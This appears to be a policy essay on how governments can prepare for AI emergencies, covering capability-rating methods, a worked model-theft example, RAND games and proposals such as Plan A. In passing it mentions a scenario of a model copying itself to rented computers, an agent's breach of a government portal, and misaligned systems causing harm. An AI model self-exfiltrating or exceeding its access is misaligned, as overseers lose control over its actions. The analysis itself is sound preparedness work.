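3. Rate each capability in each scenario. Raters decide whether the scenario creates a need for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also score from 1 to 3 how much it would help and how much harm it would do.
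4. Choose a decision rule, such as favouring capabilities that help in many scenarios and rarely backfire.
5. Repeat the exercise when conditions change in ways the planners agreed on beforehand.

Setting the questions before choosing the scenarios makes it harder to fill the collection with whatever danger is in the news. Twelve of the 15 national planning scenarios that the US government once used involved terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities was also weighted toward dealing with terrorism.

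### A stolen model, worked through

One example is the ability to detect the theft of a dangerous model within a day. A thief can run the model elsewhere with only its weights, the file of numbers that training produces. The scenarios and ratings in this table are invented.

| Scenario | Needed? | Can a government improvise it? | Would the response fail without it? | Help | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
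| foreign spies copy a model that is good at hacking | yes | no | yes | 2 | 2 |
| an employee copies a model that can design pathogens and tries to sell it | yes | no | yes | 3 | 2 |
| a model copies itself to rented computers | yes | no | yes | 3 | 2 |
| a developer publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download | no | – | – | – | – |
| executives use their own company's model to seize political power | no | – | – | – | – |

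A government that wants at least some help (2 or more) without severe harm (2 or less) would count this capability as useful in three of the five scenarios. If it required decisive help (3), the total would fall to two. If it accepted only the lowest harm score, the total would be zero, because watching a company's network also means watching its staff.

The third column shows why the work has to start early. Nobody can reconstruct a theft from network records that the company never kept.

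A day's warning would usually come too late to stop the copying. A thief with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy 2 terabytes of weights in about four and a half hours. The warning could still give hospitals time to repair their software before an attack, help police find the employee before a sale, or allow a cloud company to shut down the rented computers.

Next, planners compare the target with current rules and practice. California's and Europe's reporting deadlines run from when a developer discovers an incident, and OpenAI took 54 days to record its agent's breach of the Australian Medicare portal. A one-day target has to run from the theft itself. To meet it, the company needs an alarm for unusual transfers and a duty officer who must call a named official. The official also needs legal power to order a cloud company to act.

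The government could rehearse this by having a friendly team copy a dummy file without warning, then timing how long the news takes to reach the official. A delay of nine days, for example, would show the ministry how much faster its reporting needs to be.

Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights from American companies, and that both parties in Congress would support a law requiring better security. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, recommend that intelligence agencies help AI companies detect spies, and that officials use a government facility to test guidelines for securing weights.

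### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues had time to rate only 13 of their 65 capabilities, and at most two people rated each one. They treat the results as tentative. They judged that a government would need to prepare in advance for 12 of the 13. Loss of control and concentration of power left the largest gaps between what a government would need and what it could improvise. The gaps for biological attacks and cyberattacks were smaller because existing agencies could do some of the work.

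Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under most decision rules, because coordination is useful in most emergencies. The main exception was the rule that counted only decisive help, since coordination seldom ends an emergency. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for containing a deployed model.

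Mengesha and colleagues therefore suggest naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking which contacts with AI companies and foreign regulators already work. Both steps require few resources, and the Medicare case supports them because the Australian government lost nine days passing a warning between its own offices.

In some loss-of-control scenarios, the raters judged 12 of the 13 capabilities indispensable. If they are right, a government with ten of them might be little better off than one with none. No state has ever handled such a crisis, so this is an informed guess. The method also identifies which capabilities a ministry should hold without specifying triggers for investing in them, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge.

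### RAND's scenario games

The 26 games RAND ran in 2025 and early 2026 drew on five scenarios. Two concerned energy, one in Europe and one on the Korean Peninsula. The others were called Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, and Business and Civil Society. In all five, artificial general intelligence advanced faster than governments could manage it. Players had to propose an immediate response and longer-term measures. RAND then listed the capabilities and playbooks (instructions prepared for a particular crisis) that players thought necessary in a period when public consent, the economy and technical control might all break down.

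A separate series of seven games shows in more detail what players found missing. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on these games describes a Chinese influence campaign that exploited American anger about job losses and AI safety, then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers played the president's senior security advisers for two hours at a time. They ran into several problems:

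- They could not establish who was behind the campaign quickly enough to respond, because protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage overlapped.
- State and local officials might face the attacks first, without clear communication with federal agencies.
- The United States and its allies had no adequate way to identify an attacker and respond together.
- Diplomatic, economic and cyber measures might not be enough against a campaign that moved so fast.

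Players also thought the propaganda worked mainly because its audience already distrusted the government and AI companies. RAND recommends clearer lines of authority, playbooks, faster information sharing, more government knowledge of AI development, and retraining for workers.

Games like these are good at exposing confusion about who decides. If two players each assume that the other's department will call the governors, they have found a real gap, even if the scenario is unlikely. The evidence for a gap is stronger when seven groups run into it than when only one does.

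But all seven groups played the same scenario, in which China was responsible and hard to identify, so the players' difficulty in naming an attacker was partly built into the scenario. A game also cannot show how likely its scenario is, or whether a power that looks adequate on paper would work in practice. Law students may miss constraints that a serving official knows about. A ministry would learn more by repeating the exercise with the people who would be on duty in a real crisis, on a day they did not choose.

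### Radical Optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while spending freely on the ability to regulate well later. They make four assumptions:

- AI might transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and might do so within ten years.
- Nobody knows what form it will take, or which rules would suit it.
- A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.
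- Governments need years to build the institutions for that oversight.

If all four hold, detailed rules written today will probably fail to achieve their purpose, but a government that waits for proof will have no time to prepare. Winter and Bullock therefore favour confidential reports to government, published safety policies, outside audits and protection for employees who report serious dangers. These measures would cost companies little. The two estimate that under a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration, about five companies would each have emailed the Commerce Department once every few months.

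They also want regulators to be able to update legal definitions. The California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. A regulator could have changed the $100 million threshold quickly, while legislators would have needed a new bill.

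Britain's embryo law supports this part of the argument. Ministers extended the list of research purposes in less than six months, but the definition of an embryo was fixed in the Act, so judges had to stretch it to cover cloning.

The history of nanotechnology is less encouraging. The Environmental Protection Agency could legally demand information about nanomaterials from the start, but it did not issue a mandatory reporting rule until 2017. Giving an agency more powers and staff achieves little if it doesn't have to use them. Winter and Bullock suggest "if-then" rules, which take effect when a specified event occurs. Such rules would help if legislators define the event before a crisis.

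Their argument about money is weaker. They would spend almost without limit, arguing that even a 5 per cent chance of improving the outcome would justify the cost. Nearly any proposal could pass that test, so it does not help a minister choose between them. Money may also not be the main constraint, because an agency that assigns its few AI specialists to a poor project cannot use them on a good one.

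### The 23 low-regret measures

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to "pace" automated AI development. They wanted the technical and political means to slow AI systems that do AI research. In August, Fist and colleagues, writing for the American think tank Institute for Progress, responded with 23 preparatory measures.

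They found good evidence that companies were automating more of their research, but much less evidence of how much this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be. They therefore looked for measures worth taking even if the danger proved small. The measures also had to focus on serious and irreversible harm without slowing the spread of existing AI, penalising careful companies and countries, or creating a regulator that others could easily misuse.

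One proposal would give CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, at least $84 million a year. Several others concern verification, or checking what a data centre is doing without seeing its secrets. For example, a meter recording a building's power use could help show whether a model is being trained there, because training usually draws more power than running a model and produces large coordinated peaks. Inspectors could also spot-check the calculations by re-running a small sample. However, an operator determined to cheat might disguise the power signal. By one optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on such problems.

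Verification research is a good example of a low-regret measure, since it costs little and an agreement may be impossible without it. Two of the other measures, supplying more electricity to AI data centres and making them easier to build, are weaker examples. They would help companies build more powerful AI sooner, and anyone who thinks speed is the main danger would regret them. They resemble Collingridge's hedging circle, in which extra power stations created the demand that planners had forecast.

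Fist and colleagues also propose a way to slow research if that becomes necessary. Officials would first set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move computers and staff to safety work, to defences for society or to wider use of existing AI. They give some examples of thresholds, which they stress are not proposals:

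- models improve faster than a set rate
- an AI system finds an efficient attack on a widely used form of encryption
- someone uses AI to design and make an effective biological weapon with cheap commercial equipment
- a misaligned system causes more than a set amount of harm.

Events later in 2026 show that the public can be unable to tell whether anyone has crossed a threshold, even one as precise as the encryption example. Anthropic's published results on lattices would not have met that threshold, because the attack is impractical at the sizes in use. American agencies announced discoveries in December that might have met it, but they withheld the details, including which systems were affected.

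The rate of improvement is harder to use. At a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, some experts saw AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation was coming, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Fist and colleagues reply that people who disagree about the future may still agree on what to do if a certain number is reached. This is the best reason for setting thresholds before anyone knows which company will cross one first.

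Crossing a threshold would only make officials consider action. Szilard's 1939 plan for a uranium pile had a similar weakness, because nobody had the authority or money to carry it out. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the report, Fist, Khan and colleagues also say they are unsure whether the benefits of slowing AI research would outweigh the drawbacks.

### Plan A

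The most ambitious proposal is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which appeared in July 2026. It describes year by year how the world might delay superintelligence until 2040 under what the group calls Plan A. The group presents this as a recommendation and does not expect it to happen. ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* summarises the stages:

| Period | What happens |
|---|---|
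| 2029 | the United States and China agree to pause new models but keep using existing ones |
| by 2030 | most countries join a consortium that manages AI development |
| 2030 to 2035 | AI spreads through the economy, with its abilities held at the level of top human experts |
| 2035 to 2039 | the limit stays while researchers learn to train AI that is reliably honest and to check that it is |
| from 2040 | governments relax the limit and allow superintelligence |

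By 2035 in this scenario, AI does about 85 per cent of all work and the economy doubles every year. The group considers such drastic measures necessary because it estimates a 10 to 30 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction.

The pause depends on each country being able to check that the other is complying. Rodriguez and Cox report the group's estimate that about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare. The first equipment for these checks would cost less than $10 billion. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip factories, buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections, and software in the chips would eventually let either government stop the chips from running. Companies would also have to publish their research.

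Critics have called these rules a global surveillance system. Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed some writing to Plan A, compares them to American controls on addictive medicines, which also require registration and inspection and have not created a police state. The comparison is fair for registration and inspection but not for remote shutdown, since no foreign government can close an American pharmacy that way.

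Cheating is a more serious problem. As *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* points out, a pause cannot stop every secret project, and the longer the pause lasts, the greater the risk that one succeeds. Under Plan A, the pause and the limits on AI would last about eleven years.

Another difficulty is deciding who gives up an advantage first, which deadlocked the talks on the Baruch Plan in 1946. Plan A avoids part of this problem because each country would regulate its own companies and could stop the other's chips if the other broke the agreement. But the country with the best AI would still have to publish its methods and give up its lead before it knew whether the agreement would last. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. Timewell's *ai 2040 forecast explained* (2026) reports that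 the group itself puts the chance of anything like the plan happening at 3 to 15 per cent.

In *How to pace the US frontier*, the group (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) now suggests that the United States might instead start with rules for its own companies and seek an agreement later. They argue that this would slow China too, because the American models that Chinese companies could copy or steal would be less advanced.

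In a follow-up post, *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) defends writing such a detailed scenario. Larsen argues that plans meant to fit many futures are hard to judge because nobody has worked through their difficulties in even one of those futures. Mengesha and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that preparations for a single scenario rarely suit the emergency that arrives.

Planners can use each method to correct the other. They could add Plan A to a collection of thirty other scenarios and list what the plan requires, such as a register of chips, trained inspectors and working verification equipment. Several of these requirements also appear among the 23 measures. A government could start on them without deciding whether it wants a treaty.

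### Resilience and institutional reform

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think the speed of the change will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations adapt. In their view, both AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics overlook this. The executives expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, and the critics concentrate on slowing it down.

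Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may find new drugs much faster, but patients will still wait years for clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues would ask whether regulators can make trials faster and keep them safe, rather than conclude, as some people would, that AI will change little.

They apply the same approach to danger. They expect powerful models to remain widely available, so they do not want safety to depend on keeping the models secret or well behaved. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence. The 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* makes the related argument that drastic measures against superintelligence would do more harm than good if AI turned out to resemble earlier technologies.

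Resilience has the practical advantage of helping whatever the cause of a failure. A hospital that can run for a week without its computers is better protected against an AI agent, a criminal gang or a burst pipe, and staff can start the back-up plan before anyone identifies the cause. The ability to switch quickly between encryption algorithms has the same advantage.

Institutions adapt slowly. Moving to new encryption, for example, has typically taken 10 to 20 years. If AI advances much faster than that, defences may arrive too late. Resilience also works only if society survives the initial harm, and the AI Futures Project doubts that it would.

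The two groups therefore disagree mostly about speed, and they could gather evidence on it. Kapoor and colleagues run tests in which AI agents attempt long, open-ended research. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. The researchers plan to repeat the tests with better models. If the agents began to succeed, the case for setting thresholds now would be much stronger.

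### Comparing AI with earlier technologies

All these plans draw on history, and RAND has compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. The table covers the same five questions for each.

| | Lead time | Early developers | Ease of copying | Early funding | Measurable trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | almost six years | a few governments | hard without large plants and rare materials | public | yes, physicists could measure whether a chain reaction would work |
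| The internet | about three years to the first network, in 1969 | a few research groups | easy | public | no single event |
| Encryption software | decades, since export rules came before personal computers | many programmers | very easy | public and private | no single event |
| Gene splicing | none, since the method already worked | many university laboratories | easy for trained biologists | mostly public | partly, because officials could classify each experiment |
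| Advanced AI | ten years so far, from the 2016 White House report | several large companies | hard to train, easy to copy | mostly private | for some abilities, but not for its arrival as a whole |

Nuclear weapons, the favourite comparison, resemble AI in only some ways on these questions. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of chips in buildings that inspectors can find, much as making a bomb takes uranium and large plants. This similarity supports the parts of Plan A that deal with chips and data centres, but DeepSeek's low training cost suggests it may fade.

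A finished model is more like encryption software. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad even though American export law treated strong encryption as a weapon. By 2000 the government had relaxed most of those rules. Officials had had decades to prepare, but that helped little once anyone could copy the program. The same would be true of stolen model weights, which, like the encrypted messages in Mosca's inequality, cannot be taken back. A government therefore needs to protect weights before it knows how dangerous they are.

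NIH could enforce its rules on gene splicing by withholding grants, but most AI developers do not depend on government grants. Britain's embryo law is a better model here because it requires a licence no matter who funds the work.

Regulators currently have an advantage because only a few large companies develop advanced AI, and they are easier to watch than many small ones. That advantage shrinks each time a company publishes a powerful model for anyone to run.

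AI fits the older cases least well in its triggers, because its general ability is hard to measure. An embryo's age in days is easy to record, and a physicist can measure how many neutrons carbon absorbs. Testers can measure whether a model finds software flaws, but no single test shows that AI has begun to match experts in most intellectual work. Several narrow triggers, each tied to a particular response, would be easier to defend than one trigger for advanced AI in general.

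### Were the cases chosen to fit?

Anyone can find a historical case to support almost any policy. Winter and Bullock draw opposite lessons from nuclear technology, citing nuclear power to show that governments can regulate too much and nuclear weapons to show that some technologies cannot be left to the market. Both points may be right, but the fact that both technologies are nuclear supports neither. The lesson for AI depends on whether it is more like a power station or a bomb, which history cannot settle.

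Their evidence against early rules is also selective. They contrast the US government's light regulation of the early internet, which they think turned out well, with a 1992 law on home taping that personal computers soon made obsolete. Britain's embryo law is a counterexample. The Warnock Committee misjudged how soon embryo testing would arrive, and Parliament misjudged how scientists would clone, but the law lasted because a permanent regulator and ministers could adapt it. Governments that predict technology badly may still write useful rules if those rules don't depend on the predictions.

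The cases people remember are also a biased sample. Historians write about Szilard because the bomb worked. Warnings about technologies that failed or proved harmless attract much less attention, so early action looks wiser than it was. Gene splicing and Drexler's assemblers are useful cases partly because the feared disasters did not happen.

Mengesha and colleagues' method for choosing scenarios suggests a partial remedy. An analyst can decide which features matter, such as ease of copying and source of funding, before picking any cases, then look for a case to fit each combination. The analyst would then have to include encryption software as well as the atomic bomb. The choice of features could still be biased, but readers could see which ones were chosen and propose others.

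Pairs of cases that differ in one important respect are also more informative than a single famous case. Gene-splicing companies feared a harsh new law and followed voluntary rules, while makers of nanomaterials faced less pressure and mostly ignored the EPA's voluntary scheme. Two cases cannot prove that legislative pressure explains the difference in compliance, but they are a reason to doubt that the voluntary White House accord on AI will work without a credible threat of legislation. Companies' behaviour over the next year or two will show whether that doubt is justified.
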